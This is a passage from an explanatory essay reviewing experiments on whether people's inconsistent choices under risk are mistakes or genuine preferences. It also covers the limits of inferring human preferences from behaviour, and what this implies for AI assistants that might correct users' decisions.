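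In other choices the researchers divided every chance by five, leaving a 20% chance of $23 against a 16% chance of $30. If getting nothing has a value of zero, preferring the certain $23 means u($23) > 0.8·u($30), and dividing both sides by five gives 0.2·u($23) > 0.16·u($30). Anyone who maximises expected utility will therefore choose the same way both times. But people chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often in the second version. This is the common ratio effect, which is closely related to Savage's pair of answers.

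Both patterns could be errors or preferences. To check for misunderstandings, the researchers had people fill in a table for each option, listing each outcome's chance and payoff. To measure confidence, they asked people to rate each choice from 0 to 100. For the remaining method, pattern matching, they gave people similar-looking but riskless tasks, such as choosing between $23 and $(0.8 × 30), both certain. These tasks have a right answer, so if people choose the same way in them as in the gambles, their choices in the gambles may reflect the same errors.

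| Method | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Check for misunderstandings | People played safe in 75% of choices with correct tables and 67% of those with errors | Playing safe does not come from misunderstanding |
| Ask about confidence | People played safe in 43% of choices they rated below 50 and 78% of the rest | Gambling is the error |
| Match patterns | People took the "safe" option in 64% of riskless tasks, where 50% would be right, and in 76% of risky ones | Playing safe is the error |

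An assistant that relied on confidence would steer people towards the certain $23, while one that relied on pattern matching would steer the same people towards the gamble. An assistant that checked for misunderstandings would not try to change most people's choices.

### Why the methods disagree

Low confidence in a choice doesn't always indicate an error, because people can have doubts for many reasons. In a follow-up with 600 new participants, the researchers described eight possible reasons, illustrated each with a man choosing between two social events, and asked people which best explained their own doubts. For risky choices, a top-rated reason suggested a possible error, such as not understanding the options or using a dubious mental shortcut, only 22% of the time. Half the time, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes an 80% chance of $30 may say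 she is not very confident because she knows she could get nothing, but that gives her no reason to think she chose badly.

In the riskless tasks, by contrast, reasons that suggested a possible error ranked first 52% of the time, so a low rating means different things in different settings. More careful wording helped only a little. When the researchers asked how certain people were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and the available information, that share rose from 22% to 38% for risky choices.

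Pattern matching had a different flaw. Many people thought the riskless tasks were risky, and when they did, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time. When they didn't, they took it 53% of the time, close to what it should have been. A smaller part of the resemblance seems to come from people distrusting their own arithmetic. When the second option paid more, 93% chose it if only the first option required a calculation, but 84% did if only the second required one.

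The economist Ryan Oprea had used the same kind of comparison to argue that familiar patterns in risky choice contain little that policymakers should respect. After other researchers found that the resemblance between risky and riskless tasks came mainly from people who had failed comprehension questions, he replied that such people might be inattentive and take similar shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should be less risk averse in the real gambles, but Bernheim and colleagues found that they were slightly more so. In their main experiment, people who made no comprehension errors chose the safe option in 77% of choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, compared with 71% for the others, yet they were almost unbiased in the riskless tasks. Oprea's own data point somewhat the other way on the gambles, so the question remains open. Still, people who are cautious only when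 a choice involves real risk look much more like people with a preference than people who calculate badly.

Checking for misunderstandings worked best, but it still failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answers. It probably misses a larger share in real gambles, which people can misunderstand in more ways. So the correct tables show only that nobody has yet shown small-stakes risk aversion to be an error, not that it is a preference.

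Bernheim and colleagues worry more about false positives, where a test flags a sound choice as improvable, than about misses. They want to discard unreliable choices and infer what people value from the rest. If one test misses a bad choice, another may catch it, but more tests can't recover the evidence of what a person wants that is lost when a good choice is wrongly discarded. They add that anyone who proposes to overrule free choices must meet a high standard of proof. Both arguments apply to an assistant, and a later section discusses how much weight a decision rule should give to false corrections.

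In the riskless tasks, 65% of the choices that went with a faulty table were right anyway. Bernheim and colleagues still consider these choices poor evidence of what people value, because a person who misunderstood the options and chose well was lucky. But an assistant that switched every choice that went with a faulty table would have made things worse about two times in three. Finding a misunderstanding is therefore a good reason to explain the options again, but not to assume that the other option is better.

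### Opposite goals, identical choices

All three methods ask people questions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers their preferences from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this inference cannot work without further assumptions, however much behaviour the system observes.

We can describe a person by a goal R, which scores possible actions, and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any goal and any behaviour, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal.

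Suppose an assistant watches the president of an airline that builds its own planes. She declines to start a plane that would lose money, but finishes an equally unprofitable one after spending $10 million on it. Building a plane scores −1 and not building it scores 0, so a higher score means more profit. Her planner might be "pick the higher score, unless you have already spent money, in which case pick the lower". This matches both of her choices, and describes a woman who wants profit and has a sunk-cost bias.

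Now reverse everything. Score building at +1, so that she wants to lose money, and let her planner be "pick the lower score, unless you have already spent money, in which case pick the higher". She again declines the new plane and finishes the old one. In symbols, define the opposite planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

since the two minus signs cancel. This works for any goal and planner, so the opposite pair fits every choice she could ever make.

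| What she wants | How she chooses | Nothing spent | $10 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Well, except after spending money | Declines | Finishes |
| Losses | Badly, except after spending money | Declines | Finishes |
| To finish what she starts | Always well | Declines | Finishes |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Declines | Finishes |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter. The explanation in which the president wants losses is hardly more complicated than the one in which the president wants profit, because adding two minus signs turns a computer program for one into a program for the other. The explanations in the last two rows may be simpler still, since neither requires a bias that switches on and off. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanations people find reasonable are generally more complicated than these rivals, so a preference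 for simplicity favors the rivals.

Nobody would take the second row seriously, because we assume that company presidents don't want to lose money. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and argue that we bring it to the evidence rather than learn it from the evidence. The dispute between the first row and the third is harder to settle. Finishing the plane is an error if she wants profit, but it is what she should do if she wants to finish what she starts.

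Their example is a poker hand. Alice has very good cards, but Bob has been betting as though his are better. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but the call fits both. Seeing how Alice reached her decision might show which goal she has, if one could tell which parts of her thinking were about the cards and which were about Bob.

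Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of having the assistant simply ask people whether a choice was a mistake, because people's views of their own rationality change with the order of the questions and the arguments they have heard. Speaking is also a kind of behaviour, so in principle the theorem applies to it too. A woman who says "yes, that was a mistake" might want to mislead us. Reflective endorsement therefore still depends on a normative assumption, that people who have thought about a choice usually mean what they say about it. This is a much weaker assumption than that they always choose well, and most of us rely on it daily.

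### The inversion problem

The difficulty also affects systems that people already use. *The Inversion Problem* (2023), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan, describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what a household eats and orders more of it. Its owner has little self-control around Doritos, so used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and fills the shelves with large bags. It correctly predicts what its owner will eat, although the owner wanted it to learn what they would like to eat.

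Working back from behaviour to a state of mind has been called an inversion problem. A submarine commander faces a similar one, because sonar measures only how long an echo takes to return, and it takes physics to turn that time into a distance. An algorithm that stocks a pantry needs psychology to infer what people want from what they eat, and more data on eating will not replace it.

Experts' judgments raise the same issue. Developers usually train a system to read X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, because data on the patients' actual conditions are rarely available. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A system that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn the errors they make when tired. Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no such system that corrected for fatigue, and most did not record how long the radiologist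 had been working.

Their best real-world evidence comes from an audit of Facebook, whose post-ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race lower than users' interest in them justified. When researchers asked users directly, the users said they valued posts by friends of either race about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. People probably scroll through posts with little thought but choose friends more carefully, so their clicks contain a bias that their friend requests do not. A laboratory experiment supports this explanation, since time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

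This suggests comparing quick behaviour with slower behaviour. If people click on something constantly but rarely read it to the end, their clicks may not reflect what they want. A company could also survey a small group of users about what they value, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. Survey answers might show, for instance, that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos but 18-year-old athletes don't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out, though, that less automatic behaviour is still biased, just less so. They hope only for an automated pantry that readily orders vegetables but doesn't assume that people do or don't want the Doritos.

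### Recent attempts

Most systems that infer goals still assume that people choose well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods from economics and computer science and find that both fields treat people as maximising a reward, with some random variation. This can work, as when Google used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. But route choice is a favourable case, since people repeat many of their journeys and find out quickly when they have chosen badly.

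*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes the assumption slightly. It models a person who chooses badly at first and improves with practice, like someone who tries various kinds of film before discovering a love of thrillers. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for them, roughly by copying their latest choice. But it cannot reliably learn how much better that option is than the others. This matters for correction because an assistant needs to know whether a user's second choice would be a small disappointment or a disaster. The model also assumes that choices improve with practice, and a bias may not fade that way.

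Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study biases that persist. Suppose a woman tries two sleeping pills. Pill A gives her a good night 60% of the time and Pill B 40% of the time, but she takes morning grogginess as a sign that a pill has worked. As a result she counts 10% of her good nights as successes and 90% of her bad ones. Pill A then seems to work on

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of nights,

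and Pill B, by the same sum, on 58%. She will tend to settle on Pill B. So will an unbiased woman for whom the pills really do work on 42% and 58% of nights. Biechy and colleagues prove that if two such people start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their choices follow exactly the same pattern for ever. An assistant that sees only which pills they take can do no better than guess which woman is biased. If it could also see how well they slept, it could tell them apart.

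The same authors show that experiments can reveal confirmation bias, which leads a person to explain away bad results from a favourite option. If that option suddenly fails many times in a row, an unbiased person will drop it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds of testing were enough to tell the two apart quite well. The test may not work for other biases. For example, someone who overlooks good results but sees bad ones clearly would react to the failures much as an unbiased person does.

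Nobody should run this test on real users as it stands. Biechy and colleagues say that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and that 16 failures in a row would drive people away. They also note that a person who sticks with an option may be right about it. Their theory gives a reason to gather evidence beyond behaviour, but talking to people is a more natural way to do that than this test.

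*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes this approach with people who teach a robot by demonstration. If someone carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, they may not care about the laptop or may not have noticed it, and the demonstration looks the same either way. The robot therefore states what it has inferred, such as "I don't think the laptop matters to you", and invites further demonstrations to correct it. This is close to reflective endorsement, except that the person corrects what the robot has inferred about them before the robot corrects anything they do.

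Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* for training AI systems less on observed behaviour and more on explicit axioms, because people are fairly good at stating rules of rational choice but rather bad at following them. This is attractive where everyone accepts the rules. For the gambles above, however, it assumes that breaking the rules is an error, which is the question at issue.

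### Sensible shortcuts

Some psychologists would object that many so-called biases are not defects. Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules of thumb can work very well in the environments they suit, a view called ecological rationality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly agree. They write that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes much better, where the world is fairly predictable and people have had plenty of practice.

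This is a difficulty for reflective endorsement, which relies on the judgment people reach after deliberating. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why. If she had to defend her judgment against an assistant's list of normal readings, she might wrongly concede that she had overreacted. An assistant should therefore be slower to question quick judgments from people who have had long practice with prompt feedback, even if they would probably concede that they were mistaken.

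A related defence begins from the cost of thinking, which Savage had already conceded with his digit of π. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are among those who have developed the idea of resource rationality, on which a good method of choosing is one that maximises

(expected value of the choice) − (cost of the thinking).

Suppose that comparing forty phone contracts would take three hours and save $20. Someone who values her time at more than about $7 an hour is better off taking the first decent contract she sees.

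Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether one could still infer people's goals from their behaviour by treating each bias as the best use of a limited brain in some ancestral environment. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

A sensible shortcut can still lead to a choice that could be improved, which is why Bernheim and colleagues prefer the word "improvable" to "mistake". The woman with the phone contract made no mistake, given the time she would have needed to find a better one, but her contract may still be poor. Bernheim and colleagues define an improvable choice from a planner's point of view, and an assistant that can compare forty contracts in seconds has that point of view.

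The distinction affects what an assistant should say. It has good reason to mention that another contract is $20 cheaper, but no reason to tell her that she was biased. She will probably be glad to know about the cheaper contract, unless she chose the more expensive one for a reason other than price. Reading the suggestion and deciding whether to trust it also takes effort, which may be worth it to save $20 but would not be to save 20 cents.

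### Is there a rational agent inside?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people have true preferences, which biases obscure and a good enough method could recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that behavioural economists treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. The three call this approach preference purification, and argue that it implicitly models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how the agent's wishes are expressed.

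A man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He may have no true preference between them, although a purifier would say that he does and that the layout disturbs it. Even with the information, attention and self-control that *Nudge* asks for, he might not rank one above the other regardless of where they are. He could know how the cake tastes and what it does to his waistline, and still like both. He can work out by correct reasoning which option serves his aims only if those aims already favor one of them.

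This would be a serious problem for the methods above. Bernheim and colleagues define an improvable choice by the person's own aims, and if those aims don't rank the cake against the fruit, there is no right answer for the planner to know. They allow for something like this, since one of their eight reasons for low confidence was that a person may have "fuzzy" preferences. An assistant that treated the man's hesitation as noise around a hidden preference would be inventing that preference.

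The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the critique in *On the Econ within* (2016). He separates three claims in it: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, the president who hasn't heard of the rival's plane wants to make money and has missed a fact, so we can say with some confidence what she would do if she knew it. We can say this without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

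*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, a purified preference is one that fits with the rest of what the person thinks and wants, and no inner agent has to hold it already. This seems to describe Savage's case better, although he could have made his answers fit together by changing either one.

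Reflective endorsement can work as a test without an inner agent, because it depends only on what the person says after thinking. The man at the counter might reflect and decide that he would rather be someone who eats fruit, but he would then be forming a preference, not reporting one he had all along. An assistant that had already moved the fruit to the front, on the grounds that this was what he really wanted, would have acted on a preference he had not yet formed.

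## Do people disown inconsistent choices about risk?

Savage gave up one of his answers to Allais and kept his axiom, but he had built a theory on that axiom. People with no theory to defend might keep their answers instead. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested this by having people make choices about risk, telling them that some of their choices break an axiom, and asking whether they want to change anything.

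In an early experiment of this kind, published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices and read arguments for and against five postulates of decision theory. He then discussed the postulates with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices (described in Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball 2020, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*). Most of the choices obeyed the postulates, either from the start or after the discussion. That seems to support Savage, but later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have influenced the executives without meaning to. The executives could probably guess which answers he preferred.

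In 1974 Slovic and Tversky replaced the conversation with written arguments. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, with no real money at stake. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for obeying it, those who had obeyed it read an argument for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people considered arguments on both sides and rated the one against the principle as more convincing, yet most of them obeyed the principle in the Allais problem. If an assistant had asked these people which argument they agreed with and used their answers to predict their choices, many of its predictions would have been wrong.

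### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck first found out which axioms people wanted to follow. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The researchers paid each participant for one of their decisions, picked at random at the end, so any decision could cost them money.

In the first part, participants saw rules drawn as patterns of coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery that paid between $0 and $30. They could let a rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, and another six were their opposites, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, we will choose C over A". These control rules measured how many people would accept any rule at all, whether from laziness, confusion or a wish to please. About 85% of participants accepted each axiom, and about 10% accepted each control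 rule.

The second part had 33 choices between lotteries, many modelled on experiments in which people had often broken the axioms. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the last stage, reconciliation, people saw that a choice conflicted with a rule and could change either, both or neither. Suppose a woman has accepted the rule that removing an option she didn't choose should not change her choice. Offered a 40% chance of $6, a 20% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $7, she takes the chance of $10. When the $7 lottery is removed, she takes the chance of $6. The $7 lottery is a worse version of the $10 one, and its presence probably made the $10 one look better. She then sees the rule next to her two choices, with a note explaining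 that following the rule would have led to a different choice.

Participants who had accepted an axiom broke it 468 times. In 47% of these cases they changed their choices to fit the axiom, so the violations were mistakes in the sense used here. In 13% they dropped the axiom, so the violations were intentional. In 37% they left both as they were, which fits neither description. Nielsen and Rehbeck also call the 13% mistakes because, in their view, these people had been wrong to accept the axiom.

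The average hides large differences between the axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed the choice | Dropped the axiom | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same options come up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Don't change your choice when an option you rejected disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
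| Branch independence | Don't change your choice when an outcome shared by both lotteries changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Don't change your choice when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people either dropped the axiom and also changed their choices, or changed their choices but still violated the axiom. Independence and branch independence are closely related to the sure-thing principle, but the figures for branch independence come from only 22 violations.

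Some people kept both a rule and a choice that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many were tired, since some had as many as 22 conflicts to consider. People left both unchanged 31% of the time at their first opportunity to resolve a conflict with a given rule and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to keep a choice for themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to consider. In that version, the figure rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. But a person can also accept a rule in general and make an exception to it, just as someone who believes in keeping promises can break one to visit a sick friend.

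### Violations that people may not understand

The figures for dominance are odd, because this was the axiom that most people accepted and it seems the hardest to object to. One of the questions was a choice between these lotteries, with the chance of each prize in brackets:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1.25 (10%) | $9 (5%) | $9.75 (85%) |
| Lottery B | $1.25 (5%) | $1.50 (5%) | $9.75 (90%) |

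B is better than A because both lotteries have a 90% chance of paying at least $9, but B is more likely to pay $9.75 and less likely to pay only $1.25. Someone who compares only the prizes will prefer A, because its middle prize is $9 instead of $1.50 and the other two prizes are the same. According to the online appendix to Nielsen and Rehbeck, of the 59 people who had accepted the dominance rule and then chose A on this question, 20 switched to B, 11 dropped the rule and 27 changed neither.

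Some people may not have bothered to switch because B is worth only five cents more than A on average. But in a similar question the better lottery was worth $1.36 more, and 17 of 32 people still left both unchanged. Many of them probably had not seen why their lottery was worse. If so, a note on a screen had not given them the understanding that Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition of a mistake requires.

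Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one axiom at a time, testing whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. The original analysis had pooled all six axioms and treated every violation as independent, although one person could commit many of them. After correcting these problems, Bayle and colleagues found that the difference in willingness held up only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They concluded that people see violations of only those two axioms as mistakes.

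This conclusion is too strong for some of the other four. Only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite of consistency, and they violated it just seven times in total, so there was little to compare with. The conclusion is more convincing for independence, where Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people also supports it. Participants in that experiment resolved 31% of their violations of independence by changing their choices to fit it, and the figure was also 31% for violations of its opposite.

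The online experiment also included ten puzzles in the style of the bat-and-ball problem, which measure whether people check their first answer. Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped it. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped independence. If careful reflection led people to change their choices, we would expect the opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that quick answers can indicate strong preferences, and that people may use rules to settle choices they find difficult. Both are possible, but deference to the rule would explain the results at least as well.

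Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only the irrelevant-alternatives axiom. 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its opposite, so many people cannot have thought very hard about either. Those who accepted the axiom but broke it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. People in the new experiment were still more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than its opposite, but even for this axiom they left most violations uncorrected.

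Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains which axioms people return to. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about, while irrelevant alternatives and transitivity did not. But they also suggest that people who keep breaking independence are rejecting it. An assistant would need to know which explanation is right, because a better explanation of the axiom may help someone who doesn't understand it, while someone who understands and rejects it has already answered whether they endorse it.

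### Reasons for breaking a rule

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments, people saw rules but no reasons for breaking them. Economists at the University of Osnabrück supplied such reasons in a 2024 paper, which repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people and real money. Sixty people broke the sure-thing principle at first, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. The other 87 obeyed it at first, but after reading Allais's argument, 31 of them broke it in the way he had defended and two broke it in the opposite way. The total number of people breaking the principle therefore hardly changed, from 60 to 61.

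The kind of violation did change. Allais had a reason for taking the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, but nobody seems to have offered a reason for doing the reverse. Before reading the arguments, the people who broke the principle were split fairly evenly between the two patterns. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 who broke it followed Allais's pattern. Reflection appears to have removed many violations that had no justification and added some that had one. This is partly to be expected, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. Some of the switching may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no group chose again without reading an argument.

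These results conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck's less than they seem to. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of the people who had broken the principle, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected 34% of their independence violations. But Nielsen and Rehbeck gave nobody a reason to stop following an axiom, whereas the Osnabrück economists also challenged people who had followed the principle, and more than a third of those people changed their minds too.

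The Osnabrück economists published a follow-up in 2025. Bayle and colleagues describe it as a second large experiment in which people kept breaking the axiom after hearing the case for it. In it, the economists also criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck for excluding people who had rejected an axiom from the start, since those people might be the most likely to break it on purpose.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) made three main changes to Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with these criticisms in mind. They removed the control rules, because any sensible rule looks attractive next to an absurd one. They displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay on the same draw. And they let people revisit all their choices about an axiom together, regardless of whether they had accepted or broken it.

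The new display was meant to show why someone might want to break an axiom. One of the choices was between these two lotteries, with the chance of each column at the top:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the dominance axiom, because both give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. But a person who takes the first lottery and draws the last column gets nothing, and knows that the second would have paid €30. She might sensibly give up a small advantage to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 of every 100 people chose the second lottery.

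With this design, Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. Their main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms, which gave 948 cases. In 59% of the cases, the person never broke the axiom. In another 16%, the behaviour was hard to interpret, for example because someone ended up wanting to follow an axiom but still broke it. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. Of the 237 people, 26 never broke any axiom, 26 made only mistakes and 55 broke axioms only on purpose. More than half fit none of these groups.

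Herweg and colleagues' own checks count against regret as the explanation for the difference. About half of the 237 people saw the same information in a written list instead of the table. Earlier research had found that such lists make regret much less important, but the two groups behaved alike. A further 112 people saw only each lottery's prizes and chances, with no indication of which prizes went together, and the shares of intentional violations barely changed for three of the axioms. For the consistency axiom, this display made the paired questions identical. Nobody can avoid regret by giving different answers to the same question, yet 71% of the clear violations still counted as intentional. Perhaps these people liked both options equally, or enjoyed varying their choices.

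The share of people who broke dominance at least once was 52% with the fuller displays and zero with the plain one. The plain display would show the two lotteries above as a 38% chance of nothing, a 42% chance of €9 and a 20% chance of €30, against 42%, 38% and 20% chances of the same amounts. It also hid what people might regret, which may explain some of the difference. But people had broken dominance about as often with the written list, where regret should have mattered less, so it is more likely that many had failed to notice which lottery was better. If so, some of the dominance violations that Herweg and colleagues class as intentional were errors that their participants never noticed.

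### Whose violations count

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies include different people. When Herweg and colleagues excluded everyone who had rejected an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. The table shows the share of clear violations that were mistakes under each approach. For Nielsen and Rehbeck, this is the number of cases in which people changed their choices, divided by the number in which they either changed their choices or dropped the axiom.

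| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first accepted the axiom | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 58% | 87% | 55% |
| Transitivity | 93% | 57% | 27% |
| Consistency | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Branch independence | 100% | 38% | 9% |

Leaving people out makes violations look more like mistakes, because it removes those who never wanted the axiom. Including them can make mistakes look intentional. About seven in ten of Herweg and colleagues' intentional violations came from people who turned the axiom down at the start and never changed their minds. But they turned down an offer to have the axiom choose for them. Someone may agree with a rule and still want to make her own choices, especially if she expects to follow it anyway. Someone else may decline because he can't make sense of the coloured circles. If they then broke the axiom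 and changed nothing afterwards, they would count as breaking it intentionally, even though they had never rejected it.

The order of the axioms also differs between the two experiments. Among people who had accepted the axiom, dominance had the lowest share of mistakes in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and the highest in Herweg and colleagues'. The teams used different lotteries, and Nielsen and Rehbeck illustrated the axiom with mixtures of lotteries, whereas Herweg and colleagues stated it more exactly. The percentages therefore depend partly on how well people understood a particular explanation and pair of lotteries, so they do not measure how much people care about dominance in general.

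Removing the control rules may also have lowered acceptance of the other rules. Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' participants accepted branch independence, compared with 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's, and 54% accepted consistency, compared with 85%. The gap would make sense if the absurd control rules had made the sensible ones look better to Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. But Herweg and colleagues also changed the pictures and the wording, and called the rules "choice assistants", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the control rules. Control rules also did little to improve people's judgment in Bayle and colleagues' online experiment, where half the participants accepted one.

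### Second thoughts without a stated rule

Experimenters can avoid these difficulties by not mentioning a rule at all. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman gave people 25 choices about risk, repeated them, and then let people revise some of their answers. Benjamin and colleagues report that the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.76 on an index where 1 means complete agreement with expected utility theory. Nobody had argued for the theory, so these people were probably correcting slips. But the rise closed only about a quarter of the gap to full agreement, partly because people could revise only some of their choices.

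The effect of irrelevant options may fade even faster. In an experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and Paolo Crosetto, people could keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. Their first choices favoured an option shown beside a worse version of itself, like the $10 lottery beside the $7 one, but their final choices did not. This is good evidence that such violations are mistakes, because people corrected them without anyone suggesting they were wrong.

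Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider inconsistent choices without arguing for either one. They gave 596 students at Cornell University the same imaginary retirement investment decision in several forms. One form might describe an investment as two 50–50 gambles in a row, and another as a single gamble with a 25% chance of each of four results. After a student had answered both versions separately, the researchers showed them together and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in each. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. The researchers also asked about pairs that the student had answered consistently, so that the question alone would not reveal an inconsistency.

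Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised conflicting answers towards consistency 46% of the time, but changed answers that already agreed less than 2% of the time. Over the two sessions, the share of possible pairs that conflicted fell from 22% to 8%. Circular sets of choices, which break transitivity, fell from 38% to 5%. Some of the fall in circular choices was automatic, because the researchers invited students to rank the options and a ranking cannot be circular. But students could refuse, and sometimes did, most often because they did not know what they preferred.

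Benjamin and colleagues had split the independence axiom into six simpler steps to see which ones people resisted. Students came to accept all but one, which involved options they had given up earlier. In one version, a student turns down a safe $100,000 a year at the age of 35 in favour of a riskier investment. If it does badly, she must choose at 50 between $72,000 a year for certain and a 50–50 chance of $108,000 or $52,000. According to the axiom, she should choose as she would if the safe $100,000 had never been an option. Students' choices conflicted in this way in 14% of possible cases, both at the beginning and at the end.

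Perhaps the lost $100,000 makes $72,000 feel like a loss, so people take more risk to win some of it back. Benjamin and colleagues tested a similar explanation and found that students were about as likely to become more cautious as more daring. Still, the one step to survive reflection concerns what might have been, which Herweg and colleagues also had in mind when they designed their display. Regret may be a good reason for a few people to break an axiom, but it may not be the main reason most people do.

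When students changed an answer, the researchers asked them why. In 46% of cases, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for the axiom, because they think the questions helped students understand their own preferences. That may be right, but the second explanation could equally describe a new preference. An assistant relying on it would have no proof that the student's original choice was wrong at the time.

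If reflection uncovers preferences that people already have, their final answers should match across the two sessions much better than their first answers do. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, the first answers matched 73% of the time and the final answers 78%. This increase is encouraging, but agreement between sessions grew much more slowly than consistency with the axioms.

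### How far people were trying to please

All of these experiments could suffer from demand effects, where people change their answers to fit what they guess the questioner wants. The wording sometimes made guessing easier. In their instructions, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave one example of a rule and added that "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule", although they did not test that rule. Benjamin and colleagues told students that they had chosen one way in one question "but" a different way in another, and later recommended replacing "but" with "and".

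Several results suggest that people were not just doing as they were told. In the Osnabrück experiment, Savage's argument led 53% of the people it was aimed at to switch, while Allais's led 36% to switch. If people had switched only to please the experimenters, the two arguments should have worked equally well. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom usually kept the axiom, while those who resolved a conflict with a control rule usually dropped the rule. But people still changed their choices to fit a control rule in 20% of cases. They had little apparent reason to want to follow such a rule, so some of the 47% who changed their choices to fit a real axiom were probably also just doing as they were told. A later section considers how much further a persuasive AI could push people.

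### Which corrections people would probably accept

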